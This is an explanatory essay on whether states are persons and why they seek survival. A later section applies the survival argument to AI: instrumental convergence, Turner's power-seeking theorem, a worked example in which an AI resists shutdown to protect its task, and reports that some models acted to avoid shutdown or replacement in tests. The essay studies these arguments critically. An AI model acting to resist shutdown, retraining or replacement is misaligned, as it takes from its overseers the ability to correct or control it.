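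They have good reasons for caution. Many scientists doubt that delicate quantum effects could last long enough in a warm, wet brain to matter for thought, and it is harder still to see how they could link millions of brains. Panpsychism also needs to explain how small minds combine into a big one. In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. Citizens can talk to each other, but if the twelve men did the same, the natural result would be that each man knew the sentence, not that a thirteenth mind formed.

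### Whether the answer would change anything

*Awkward States* also objects on pragmatic grounds that research on international relations would go on as before even if Lerner were right. Scholars who treat states as conscious either work in psychoanalytic and semiotic traditions with their own justifications, or use the idea as an analytical device that has served them well without any metaphysics. Many critics object because they find talk of minds more illuminating when it is about human beings, and an argument that states could be conscious doesn't address that objection. The post concedes that Lerner might silence some critics who call the practice invalid, but says it is hard to imagine a new research tradition coming from his work.

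Whether a state is conscious seems to make no difference to explaining what it does. If one state were conscious and another had the same institutions but no consciousness, they would sign the same treaties and fight the same wars, and nobody could tell from their archives which one was conscious.

Whether a state is conscious could matter morally. If Czechoslovakia had experiences, the politicians who dissolved it ended a conscious life, and nobody at the time counted that as a harm. The harm might still have been small. Schwitzgebel compares the intelligence of the United States to that of a small mammal, and if its inner life were equally modest, its own moral claims on us might be closer to a rabbit's than to an individual citizen's.

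## Objections from reification, metaphor and anthropomorphism

Many critics object to describing states in human terms at all. They make three charges that readers often confuse, and the sentence "Iraq invaded Kuwait", about the events of August 1990, can illustrate each of them. Reification is treating a product of human practice or thought as a thing that exists independently. Someone who reifies Iraq forgets that it exists only as long as people go on acting as its soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. A metaphor is misleading when it carries over features that don't apply, as when someone infers that Iraq, like a playground bully, will behave better after a beating. Anthropomorphism, in the sense that worries moral critics, gives an institution the standing of a human being, so that Iraq's honour could be weighed against Iraqi lives.

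A person can make one of these mistakes without the others. A lawyer may know that people created Iraq and still draw bad conclusions from comparing it to a bully. A dictator may use no metaphors and still expect his subjects to die for the state.

### Reification and Jackson's reversal

Reification is the mistake of thinking that something produced by human practice could exist without that practice. We can call a state real without making this mistake. Mortgages are also products of human practice, and they have real effects, such as bankrupting people. Reductionists can reify too. Someone who replaces "the United States wants" with "the Pentagon wants" is still referring to an organisation, though a smaller one, and Wendt points out that the organisations within a state would themselves need to be reduced to individuals.

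Patrick Jackson, who organised the 2004 exchange in which Wendt's article appeared, answered Wendt's claim that "states are people too" with a reply titled "Hegel's House, or 'People are states too'". MacKay and Levin summarise its argument as the claim that people are socially constructed actors as much as states are. Jackson calls this construction "personation", meaning the social practices that make something count as an actor with certain properties. When a woman signs a lease, for example, her landlord and the courts treat the signature as hers and hold her to it next year. Similarly, when a French minister signs a treaty, other governments treat the signature as France's and hold France to it. On this view, human persons are not a more basic kind of actor to which a reductionist could reduce states.

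Wendt thinks Jackson is clearly right if his claim is only that a person is a process that lasts as long as it keeps up a boundary with the outside world. But Wendt denies that society makes persons "all the way down", because psychological persons also organise themselves, and recognition cannot supply that self-organisation.

A hermit whom everyone has forgotten still gets hungry and plans the winter's firewood, but if everyone forgot Norway, including its own officials, only land and people would be left. This difference counts against Jackson's parallel. It damages Wendt's position less than it seems to, because the recognition that keeps a state going comes largely from its own members. Taiwan survives without most foreign recognition because its officials and citizens go on treating it as a state.

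Wendt also concedes that scholars help to make state persons real by describing them. Students of international relations become diplomats, and some will treat France as a single actor because they were taught to. This weakens Wendt's argument that the success of theories about state persons would be a miracle if there were none, since part of that success may come from officials who have learned to behave as the theories describe. State persons may still be real, just as money is real even though it works only because people treat it as money. But anyone who cites the theories' success as evidence that state persons exist independently of such descriptions would be reifying them.

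Jacob Schiff was also uneasy about having to choose between real and as-if persons. His 2008 article "'Real'? As if!" criticised Wendt. Filary-Szczepanik (2020), in *Principle of economy of language and the question of anthropomorphism of state*, classes it as a genealogical critique, one that traces how an idea came to seem natural. Schiff was still willing to treat non-humans as responsible actors.

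### A model in which only humans act

Franke and Roos (2010), in *Actor, structure, process*, reject that last step. They agree with Wendt that a state is more than the sum of its members' interactions, but deny that it is a person or even an actor. In their account, people who face a problem that none of them can solve alone make rules for dealing with it, and these rules form a "structure of corporate practice". States, NATO, Greenpeace, football teams and families are all examples.

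Some of a structure's rules define the problem it deals with and its relations with other structures. An army deals with violent conflicts with other states, and further rules separate its work from that of the police. Other rules create positions, such as commander-in-chief, and connect them. The rest determine what the holder of each position can do, which is why a brigade general has options that a lance corporal lacks. Sovereignty is a rule about how such structures treat each other, and is not itself a structure of this kind because nobody holds a position in it.

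Franke and Roos hold that only human beings can act, because only they combine three qualities. They have bodies, whose strivings influence how they see a situation. They are reflexive, so they can see their own conduct as others see it. And they are capable of abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis to explain something that existing rules don't cover. In a crisis, these qualities let people drop an old routine and invent another. For Franke and Roos, structures make some actions possible and rule out others, but don't actively cause anything. Colin Wight also reserves agency for individuals, but he grants structures causal power.

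They apply the model to the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The analyst first lists the structures involved, from Iran and the United States to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and asks whether the participants agree on what the problem is. One side may think the issue is peaceful atomic energy while another thinks it is weapons. The analyst then works out which rules the people in leading positions follow, such as "Achieve the capacity to enrich Uranium" for Iran. Finally, the analyst checks whether the aims change when someone new takes over a position, because the model implies that different people will choose differently from the same set of rules.

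That implication gives the model some content, since it conflicts with Morgenthau's belief that foreign policy stays much the same under successive statesmen. But the rule about uranium looks very much like one of Iran's aims. Franke and Roos have moved it from the state's mind to a list of rules that Iranian officials follow. List would still call Iran an agent if its officials, following these rules, formed and acted on a common view of the situation and a common aim. Franke and Roos exclude this by requiring an actor to have a body. Much of their disagreement with List is therefore about how to use the word "actor", though *Neither real nor fictitious but 'as if real'* also concludes that the state has no agency of its own.

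They also suspect that what Wendt calls a group's intention is often just an unintended consequence of what individuals do. This describes an arms race that nobody wanted well. It fits less well when a divided cabinet settles on a troop level that no minister wanted, because the ministers all know what they are agreeing to and the army carries out the plan.

The most useful part of their critique is the practical point that personifying a state can make a change inside it look like a change of mind. A historian who writes that Iran "decided" to negotiate may never ask whether someone new had taken office, whether an existing office had gained powers or whether the same officials had learned something. The historian can avoid this and still use the word by asking what happened in Iranian politics to produce the decision.

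### The state-as-person as a metaphor

Höne agrees that the state-as-person is a metaphor but objects to the common claim that it is "only" a metaphor. She holds that people, scientists as much as anyone, make sense of abstract things by comparing them with familiar ones. Some metaphors merely illustrate a theory that could be stated without them, while the theory is built out of others, which she calls theory-constitutive. She argues that the state-as-person is theory-constitutive and even necessary for making sense of international relations, although agency rests with human beings.

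Anyone who uses a metaphor has to know which features carry over. Physicists and engineers long pictured electricity as a fluid, and we still talk about current and flow. The picture helps people reason about circuits, but cutting a wire stops the current, whereas water pours out of a cut pipe. When states are described as persons, memory carries over fairly well, because governments keep archives and train new staff. Tiredness is more doubtful. A newspaper may say that a country is tired of war, but its generals may be eager and its conscripts exhausted, and readers can't tell from the word whose tiredness will affect policy.

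Höne adds that the idea of a person is not fixed. She draws on constructionist psychology, which holds that people acquire selves and emotions through talking with one another, and she stresses that concepts of self and emotion differ between cultures. A theorist who pictures a person as self-contained and calculating will therefore expect different behaviour from states than one who thinks that people become who they are through their relationships. Höne's approach has an advantage over Wendt's because it exposes an assumption that theorists of rational states seldom examine, but we still need evidence about what governments do to tell which picture fits states better.

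In "Metaphor and War", an essay he circulated on the eve of the 1991 Gulf War, the linguist George Lakoff showed what the metaphor can hide. In the system of metaphors he describes, a state is a person who lives in a neighbourhood with friends and enemies. Wealth stands for the person's health and the army for their strength. Industrial countries are adults and poor ones are children.

According to Lakoff, this system lets governments present a war as a fairy tale with a villain, a victim and a hero. American leaders had two versions. In one, Iraq threatened the oil on which the American economy depended, so the United States was both victim and hero. In the other, Kuwait was the victim and the United States came to its rescue. Lakoff thought the public disliked the first version because it meant trading lives for oil, and that the second succeeded because it gave the war a moral justification.

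Both versions leave out the internal structure of a state, including its classes, religious and ethnic groups, parties and business interests. A war can be good for a country's "health" while leaving many of its citizens worse off. A related figure of speech, which uses the ruler's name for the whole state, allowed people to talk of hitting Saddam Hussein when the bombs would mostly hit other Iraqis.

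Lakoff didn't think people could do without metaphors, and the invasion of Kuwait was not a metaphor. His essay also can't show that the fairy tale affected the decision to fight. Diplomats could make a legal case against Iraq without heroes or villains, by saying it had attacked another member of the United Nations. That case also treats states as persons with rights, and people could use it as easily to oppose a war as to support one. Lakoff's criticism is strongest on the costs of war. A man beaten up for something he did is at least the one who did it, whereas a war against a state can hurt people who had no part in what the state did.

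### An experiment on personified states

Lakoff relied on his reading of public language. Dolan and McGraw (2007) found almost no systematic research on how personifying a state affects people's attitudes, so they ran an experiment in *Personifying the State*. They compared three ways of embodying a state, or giving people something concrete to think about: through its most prominent political figure, its parliament or a social group.

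Dolan and McGraw were interested in how people form opinions. In on-line processing, people adjust an overall impression each time they learn something, and may then forget the details. In memory-based processing, they form an opinion only when they need one, from whatever they can recall. Earlier research had found that people tend to judge individuals on-line. They also expect an individual to behave more consistently than a group. Dolan and McGraw therefore predicted that people would form stronger attitudes, and form them on-line, when a prominent figure embodied the state. They predicted weaker, memory-based attitudes for the parliament. The results supported both predictions, but those for the social group were inconsistent.

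If this holds outside the laboratory, someone who has learned about Iraq mainly through Saddam Hussein may have a firm opinion of the country without remembering why. Such an opinion could be hard to correct. It might also encourage people to see a rival as more unified than it is, a tendency the political scientist Robert Jervis described.

In this experiment, however, personification meant linking a state to a real human being. Theorists who write that Russia fears encirclement attribute the fear to Russia itself, whoever is president. The results are therefore better evidence about using a ruler's name for a whole state than about the language of international relations theory.

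### Anthropomorphism as a habit and as a moral claim

Filary-Szczepanik argues that scholars describe states in human terms mainly because it saves words. He reads five classic theories of international relations and finds the habit in all of them. Morgenthau wrote that France "insisted" on its need for a larger army and that Germany answered by pointing to French reserves. Even Morton Kaplan, who defined his terms much more carefully and used the technical vocabulary of systems theory, described leading states as paying less attention to the demands of others. Filary-Szczepanik noticed the appeal of such language while teaching workshops on group decision-making. His audience lost interest when he used the discipline's technical terms and listened again when he said that a state wanted or thought something.

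A short and vivid expression can survive for centuries without being accurate, which undermines Wendt's argument that a more precise concept would have replaced state persons by now if they were fictions. Brevity does not explain successful predictions, though, because "Russia is afraid" and "Russia is confident" are equally short, yet one may lead to better forecasts than the other.

Peter Lomas's 2005 objection to Wendt mainly concerns the moral consequences that may follow from accepting that states are persons, though Lomas also doubts that states are perfect corporate agents. Wendt replied in the same journal with "How not to argue against state personhood".

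Even if it were dangerous to believe that states have intentions, the belief could still be true. But Wendt can't set consequences aside altogether, because he appeals to them himself when he says that states are easier to hold to account if they take the form of persons. He also admits that describing states as persons helps to make them persons. Scholars who do this are therefore partly choosing what kind of world to encourage, and Lomas is entitled to ask whether they should describe states this way.

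The objection that states are imperfect agents is less of a problem for Wendt, because humans also forget their plans and act against their own judgement, and nobody concludes that they are not agents. But the objection does limit how much his claim that states are persons can explain. If a government can't get its own army to obey, its official intentions may explain little of what its soldiers do.

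Wendt defends the view that a group can have intentions that none of its members share. Even if he is right, this doesn't answer the ethical objection. Being accountable, which means owing something to others, is different from having moral standing, which means being owed something by them. Babies, for example, have standing but are not accountable. A state might be accountable without having any standing of its own, like a company that a court can fine but that nobody has a duty to preserve. Having intentions may help to make something accountable, but we usually think that standing depends on whether a being's life can go well or badly for it. Lomas's worry is therefore justified if people move from "Iraq intended this" to "Iraq deserves to survive", since Wendt's claim about intentions doesn't support that inference.

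### Who pays for what a state did

Franke and Roos think accountability is a bad reason to believe in state persons. They ask who would hold a state person accountable, and whether members of the government would still answer for what the state did. They fear that people would become a passive crowd watching states deal with each other. In their view, whoever acts is responsible for the act, and everyone who takes part in a structure shares responsibility for the powers it gives each position.

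This is a reasonable way to think about Saddam Hussein's guilt, but a harsh one to apply to Iraqis who could have been shot for trying to limit his powers. It also doesn't easily explain why Iraq paid about $52 billion in compensation for the invasion of Kuwait, mostly out of its oil revenue, finishing only in 2022. By then Saddam Hussein was long dead, and most Iraqis were too young to remember the invasion.

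In *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020), the political theorist Sean Fleming contrasts two theories of how a state can owe such a debt. On the agential theory, the state itself acts and is responsible for its acts, much as a human being is. On the functional theory, officials act and the law attributes their acts to the state, much as a company owes money its director borrowed on its behalf.

Suppose a finance minister borrows a billion dollars for her country. On the agential theory, the country decided to borrow and must keep its word. On the functional theory, the debt is valid as long as a rule makes her signature bind the state, whether or not the state has a mind. A guardian can similarly sign a contract for a baby who can't understand it. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes observed that an overseer can represent even a hospital or a bridge.

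Reparations are harder for the agential theory, because the agent that did the wrong has to be the one that pays. After the American-led invasion of 2003, Iraq had a new constitution, a new army and a government with very different aims. If a state's identity as an agent depends on its aims and how it reaches decisions, the state that finished paying reparations may not have been the same agent that invaded Kuwait. The functional theory avoids this problem because international law treats a state as the same legal person after a change of government. There are good reasons for this convention. Without it, a government could escape its country's debts by rewriting the constitution, and few people would lend to states.

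In an earlier article (2017), Fleming draws on Hobbes to explain sentences such as "Iraq invaded Kuwait". He argues that they name the owner of an action, meaning whoever is responsible for it, rather than the people who performed it. On this account, they are neither metaphors nor shorthand for long descriptions of individuals. We say in the same way that Smith sued Jones, even if Smith's lawyers did all the work. The account fits the language of treaties and debts very well. It fits "Russia fears encirclement" less well, because fear, unlike a lawsuit, can't be delegated to a representative.

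The functional theory still needs a rule for which acts count as the state's. In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the United Nations' International Law Commission attributes to a state what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority. This protects victims, since a government can't escape payment by claiming that its soldiers disobeyed orders. But attribution can be unfair to citizens. If a dictator borrows money and spends it on palaces, the rule that makes the loan valid leaves his former subjects to repay it. The agential theory has the same problem, because a state that pays for its own wrongdoing also uses its citizens' taxes.

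Debts and reparations require only a lasting legal person, officials who can bind it and a fund from which it can pay, so a state can owe them without being a real person. But blaming someone normally implies that they could have understood that the act was wrong and refrained. If anything besides the individual officials deserves blame for the invasion of Kuwait, it has to be an agent of some kind, and the state is one only under the agential theory.

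It is hard to say how anyone could punish a criminal state. Raymond Aron, the French political theorist, considered two penalties, taking its territory and forbidding it to arm, and asked whether a wish to punish should shape a peace treaty at all. He also pointed out that a victorious Germany could easily have used a right to punish states against Poland, France and Britain.

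## Survival as the first goal of states and of AI systems

Aron's two penalties for a criminal state, loss of territory and disarmament, would alarm almost any government because they make a state easier for a neighbour to destroy. Most political realists assume that states want above all to avoid destruction. The unitary rational actor model doesn't specify a state's goals, so theorists who want predictions have to add one, usually survival.

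One argument for treating survival as the first goal is that every other aim depends on it. A government may want to spread a religion, make its citizens rich or be left alone, and conquest would prevent all three. Waltz made this argument in *Theory of International Politics*, with an exception for states whose aim is to disappear, and Mearsheimer repeats the argument.

The argument shows that survival is useful for almost any goal, but not that it must outrank the others. If survival matters because of the aims it serves, it is worth no more than those aims, and a state could reasonably risk its existence for enough of what it wants. Sensible people likewise risk their lives climbing mountains, even though they must stay alive to do nearly anything else they want.

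A second argument, drawn from Waltz's comparison of states with firms, is that competition eliminates states that neglect their survival. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces this idea to economists who borrowed it from biology around 1950. One of them, Stephen Enke, compared successful entrepreneurs to flies found inside a warm house on a cold night, which are no cleverer than the flies dying outside. Selection can likewise explain why surviving states look prudent, but only if enough imprudent states are eliminated.

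### From survival to power

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives a relentless competition for power from five assumptions:

1. There is no authority above states.
2. States have some capacity to attack each other.
3. States can never be certain of each other's intentions.
4. The most basic motive of states is survival.
5. States think strategically about how to survive.

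None of these implies aggression by itself, and the motive in the fourth is purely defensive. But suppose two neighbouring states are content with their borders, though each could invade the other. Neither can be sure of the other's plans, and a warlike government may replace a peaceful one next year. If one state trusts the other and is wrong, it has nobody to call for help. So it arms, and its neighbour, which can't be sure what the weapons are for, does the same.

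Mearsheimer therefore expects states to fear each other, to rely on themselves and treat alliances as temporary, and to try to become stronger than their rivals, because the strongest state is the hardest to destroy. The safest state is a hegemon, which dominates all the others in its region. As evidence that fear never disappears, he points out that Britain and France began to worry about a reunited Germany as soon as the Cold War ended, despite almost forty-five years of alliance with it.

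In the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer explains that he calls great-power politics a tragedy because great powers would have to compete, and might end up at war, even if they were all satisfied with what they had. He attributes this to uncertainty about each other's intentions, combined with the lack of any higher authority to turn to if they guess wrong.

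The argument needs all five assumptions, but uncertainty supports it less than he thinks. People are never completely certain of one another's intentions, yet they don't usually arm themselves against every stranger. Slenzok argues that the assumption about uncertainty is persuasive because of a hidden assumption that national survival is an absolute goal.

A state can do better by accepting a small risk of destruction than by arming against it. Suppose everything a state values is worth 100 to it while it survives and nothing afterwards. There is a 2% chance that a neighbour will destroy it, and arming would halve that chance but use up resources worth 3. The state can expect 98 if it doesn't arm and 99 − 3 = 96 if it does, so it does better not to arm. Only a state that puts survival above everything else would arm however much it had to give up. Canada has lived beside a far stronger country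 since 1867 without trying to match its strength.

Treating survival as absolute creates a different problem for Mearsheimer. Trying to become a hegemon is dangerous, even if being one may be very safe. Slenzok repeats other critics' objection that four of the five attempts Mearsheimer discusses failed badly: those of Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II and again under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. The fifth, by the United States, succeeded in a hemisphere where its competitors were exceptionally weak. A state that valued survival above all else should be the least willing to take such a risk, unless it thought that doing nothing was even more dangerous.

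### How often states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who made the first systematic study of state death, reports in *State Death* that nearly half of the states on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. That is an average risk of roughly 1 in 300 per state per year. By comparison, about half of new American businesses close within five years. The state deaths came in waves around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars, with long quiet periods in between.

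In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) used statistics to look for the causes of state death and found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can reliably promise to leave it alone. A state's power was only weakly related to its survival, which fits poorly with the view that states should gather power to survive.

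Fazal also found that after 1945, conquest and occupation almost never destroyed states. North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is a probable exception. In her book, she credits a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced. The publisher warns that violent state deaths could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

This explanation is disputed. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), which covers only the developing world, finds that state death became less likely after 1945 for "territorial contenders" (groups that control territory, with or without recognition), but does not find the same for sovereign states. If a norm protecting sovereign states had caused the decline, one would expect the opposite.

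The number of state deaths also depends on how one defines death. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes that the political scientist Douglas Lemke includes cases in which a territorial contender replaces a government. By that standard, Afghanistan arguably died when the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, even though the country still exists.

On Fazal's narrower definition, selection now looks too weak to explain why states behave as they do. Rendall observes that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands gave up competing as great powers and outlived stronger states that kept competing. Luck and geography also affect survival. In the Second World War, Germany overran Belgium and Norway but not Switzerland or Sweden, and the quality of their foreign policies is unlikely to explain the difference.

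Waltz answers that states rise and fall even if they rarely die, and that the fittest more often reach the top and stay there. Rendall thinks this is a good reply but says it changes what competition selects for, because the policies that make a state influential are often not the ones that keep it safe. Napoleon and Bismarck did not maximise their countries' chances of survival, but each made his country the dominant power in Europe for a time. Rendall concludes that great powers tend to behave as if they sought influence rather than security. He adds that democracy has the opposite effect, because voters in liberal states value security and politicians need their votes. If he is right, then among great powers, the states political realists care most about, selection may even work against putting survival first.

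### States that gave themselves up

*what's the difference?* (2022) quotes Fazal as writing that voluntary unifications and dissolutions now far outpace violent state deaths. East Germany's parliament voted in August 1990 to join West Germany. Czechoslovakia's politicians agreed to divide their country in two. In December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed, although it had thousands of nuclear warheads and faced no invasion.

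Waltz allowed that some states value other things more than survival and might, for instance, prefer to merge with another state. This concession is sensible, but it leaves the theory with little explanation of when states will want to survive.

A defender of the assumption could say that these states did not choose to die, because they were already collapsing. This is partly true of the Soviet Union, whose president, Mikhail Gorbachev, tried hard to save it. But Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, gained from its end and helped bring it about. Saying that the Soviet Union wanted to survive does not help explain this outcome, because the explanation depends on who wanted which state to survive.

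East Germany is a counterexample to the precondition argument. Many of its citizens wanted prosperity and political freedom, and expected more of both in a larger Germany. Their state's survival was not a precondition of these aims, because another state could provide both. The argument works best for aims that only one particular state can pursue, such as keeping its own rulers in office.

*Making sense of survival* finds that scholars in Waltz's tradition give "survival" several different meanings and treat them as one. It proposes focusing on what governing elites care about, namely the stability of their regime and the territorial integrity of the state. These two aims can conflict. In March 1918 the Bolsheviks, who had seized power in Russia months earlier, signed away huge territories to Germany to keep the rest. A theorist who defines survival as keeping one's territory would call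 this a failure, but the Bolsheviks thought they had saved their revolution.

Even a clear definition would leave open how a state should pursue survival. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, argues that survival is not a self-evident starting point for politics, since nuclear-armed states now base their survival on the threat of total annihilation. This threat may make an attack less likely while making any war that breaks out far worse. A state that aims to survive can't weigh these effects against each other without some estimate of the odds.

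### Protecting an identity

In *Ontological Security in World Politics* (2006), Jennifer Mitzen argued that ontological security, a state's stable sense of who it is, can conflict with its physical security. The idea comes from the psychology and sociology of individuals, who need such a sense to have aims and act on them. They get it largely from routines, including their regular dealings with others. Mitzen applied this to states and argued that two rivals can become attached to their conflict because it sustains each one's sense of who it is. They may then prefer familiar hostility to an uncertain peace, even though peace would make them physically safer.

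Other scholars have used the idea to explain why states accept physical danger. Brent Steele applied it to Belgium in August 1914, when Germany demanded free passage for its army and promised to respect Belgium's independence after the war. Belgium refused and fought, though it had little hope of stopping the Germans on its own. On Steele's reading, Belgium could not reconcile the dishonour of submitting with its sense of itself.

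The case suggests that identity played a role, but the desire to survive could also explain Belgium's refusal. Belgian ministers had good reason to doubt a promise from a government that was about to break a treaty guaranteeing their neutrality, and they could expect Britain and France to help. To show that identity mattered, we would need evidence that they would have refused even if they had believed the promise.

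It is also doubtful that a state can need a sense of self. *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism* is sceptical of extending the idea from individuals to states. Mitzen answers such doubts partly by arguing that a state's routines help to give its society a coherent identity, which gives the members some security about who they are. But then the need may belong entirely to the members, and they will not all need the same thing, since a peace treaty that unsettles a veteran may relieve a conscript's mother.

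A more modest version avoids this problem. If officials have no shared idea of what their state stands for, they may be unable to rank its options consistently, and the state won't act as a unit. In that sense a state needs a fairly stable identity, whether or not anyone feels anxious without one. But this version drops most of the psychology, and it doesn't predict that a state will keep up a dangerous rivalry when peace could give it a different but equally stable identity.

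### Instrumental convergence

Writers on AI have made the precondition argument about machines. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special care, even a machine built to play chess would resist being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by separating final goals, which an agent has for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it achieve something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Bostrom counts keeping one's final goals unchanged as another, since an agent that stops wanting something will probably stop working for it.

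Suppose an AI system gets a payoff of 10 for completing a task and nothing if someone shuts it down first. If the chance of shutdown is 0.3, complying with whatever its operators decide is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Now suppose the system could resist shutdown and be sure of succeeding. It would resist if doing so reduced its payoff by 1, leaving 9, but comply if resisting reduced the payoff by 4, leaving 6. The two options are equally good when resisting reduces the payoff by 3, which is the average loss from the risk of shutdown.

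The system in this example doesn't value its own existence. It resists shutdown only to protect the task, so anything else that protects the task weakens its reason to resist. If another system would finish the work almost as well after a shutdown, with a result worth 8, then complying is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. That is better than resisting, even if resisting lowers the value by only 1. East Germans who thought that West Germany would serve their aims were in a similar position.

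### The theorem on power-seeking

The example assumes a task that only this system can do. A more general argument has to show how common such goals are. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in certain environments most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open.

Their theorem concerns Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves from one situation to another by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each situation a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many of these models represent shutdown as a situation that leads only back to itself, so an agent that enters it can never reach another.

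A simple case shows the reasoning. Suppose the agent can either enter shutdown or move to one of three other situations, that it will stay wherever it goes, and that it cares about its average reward in the long run. It should then go wherever the reward is highest. Take any four different rewards and distribute them among the four situations in every possible way. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of these arrangements, so in the other three quarters it is optimal to avoid shutdown. With n alternatives to shutdown, the share is

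$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

or 90% when there are nine. The result comes from a symmetry in the model, since the agent could exchange the reward of any situation for that of any other and face the same kind of choice. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's longer treatment, points out, it does not depend on attributing human instincts to machines.

The theorem is limited in an important way, because "most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, and developers don't pick reward functions at random. Only a very particular reward function encourages an agent to shut down, but developers who want a system to accept shutdown will look for one that does.

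The count also depends on how the model represents shutdown. The world goes on after someone turns an agent off, and the agent's reward may depend on what happens then. If the simple case had three situations in which the agent was off and three in which it was on, the highest reward would fall in each group equally often, and there would no longer be a majority in favour of staying on.

J. Dmitri Gallow makes a related objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random, and finds three biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and gathering resources. He concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe only weakly at best.

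Gallow and Turner disagree less than this may suggest. An agent that stays on usually has more choices later, so Gallow's third bias will often favour staying on. But a tendency to survive for the sake of later options is weaker than a general desire to survive, and it should vanish when survival brings no useful options.

The systems that companies train also differ from optimal policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an extension by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) to learned goals. Several goals may fit a system's behavior in training, and they argue that a system that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Turner himself, however, has argued that trained systems don't generally aim at reward. A dog that has learned to sit for biscuits may keep sitting when there are none, and training may similarly leave a system with habits that no reward function describes.

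### What an AI system would preserve

Mearsheimer's argument and the instrumental convergence argument both treat survival as a precondition for other aims, and its value depends on those aims. Mearsheimer's argument also requires several states that can hurt each other and can't be sure of each other's plans, whereas an agent alone in its world can have a reason to avoid shutdown. The instrumental convergence argument therefore needs fewer assumptions, but it also supports less. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and Mearsheimer's case for competition between states can't support that conjecture unless his other assumptions also hold for AI systems.

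Selection also works differently for AI systems. So far, developers and their customers largely decide which models stay in use, and they have reason to discard a model that resists correction. This should favour obedience, or at least behaviour that looks obedient. Selection could instead favour resistance if systems began to copy themselves without permission, because those that avoided deletion would leave more copies.

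Goldstein points out that an AI system may also have no territory. Borders give states a fairly clear, though imperfect, sign that their survival is at stake, because an army crossing one is easy to recognise as a threat. An AI system might run in several data centres owned by others, and its operators might close one to save electricity, so a closure would be a less clear sign that its survival was at stake.

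The hardest difference is that it is unclear what would have to survive for an AI system to survive. It could be a running copy of the system, its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) or its goal.

| What the operators do | Running copy | Weights | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one copy while others run | ends | survive | survives |
| Retrain the system for a different goal | ends | change | ends |
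| Delete it and install a new model with the same goal | ends | end | survives |

An AI system that valued survival only as a means to its goal, as Bostrom describes, would object more strongly to retraining, which could change that goal, than to the loss of one copy. It might even welcome a more capable successor with the same goal. Someone who pictured the system as an animal with one body to defend would predict the opposite. The Bolsheviks had a similar priority in 1918, when they gave up land and people to keep their project going.

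The survival of an AI-run state could also be a separate matter from the survival of the system in charge. A system with the goal of making citizens richer might arrange a merger with a neighbour, as a human government might. A system that needed the state's computers and army for some other purpose might defend the state's independence long after the citizens had stopped caring about it.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that some AI models acted to avoid shutdown or replacement in some of their tests. They disagree about why. The models may have been protecting an assigned task, misreading their instructions, or imitating the many stories in which a machine resists being shut down. A model protecting its task should stop resisting once the task is finished, or once it learns that another system will finish it, while a model imitating a story might keep resisting. *The Veto Variable*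 leaves open whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss.

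## Why rational states fight: private information and commitment problems

A state that wants above all to survive has good reason to avoid war, and so does a state that wants land or money, because war destroys things that both sides could have used. If two states fight over a province for a year and then split it evenly, both would have been better off agreeing to that split at the start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon wrote that the central puzzle about war is why it keeps happening despite these losses.

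Wars might happen because leaders are irrational, or because they enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the losses. Fearon accepted that both matter, but he asked whether two states could still fight if each were a unitary rational actor that suffered the losses from its own wars. Goldstein later used Fearon's bargaining model in his own work on AI and humanity.

### The bargaining range

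Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs them c_A and c_B, in the same units as the territory. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.

Now suppose they negotiate, and A gets a share x while B gets 1 − x. A prefers this to war if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which means that x must be less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer the settlement to war if

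$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

The shares that satisfy this condition form the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war is costly. If p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will let A have any share below 0.7.

The costs also reflect how much each side cares about the territory. A state that expects few casualties still has a high cost in this model if it sees little to gain by winning.

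This result undermines a common explanation of war, including Bueno de Mesquita's version of it. In the earlier example, a state attacked to seize a prize worth 100 because war was worth 50 to it and the status quo only 40. Those values explain why the state was dissatisfied, but not why it fought instead of asking for a better deal. If its rival had a 0.2 chance of winning and would lose 10 by fighting, war was worth 10 to the rival, and any deal that gave the first state between 50 and 90 would have been better for both than war.

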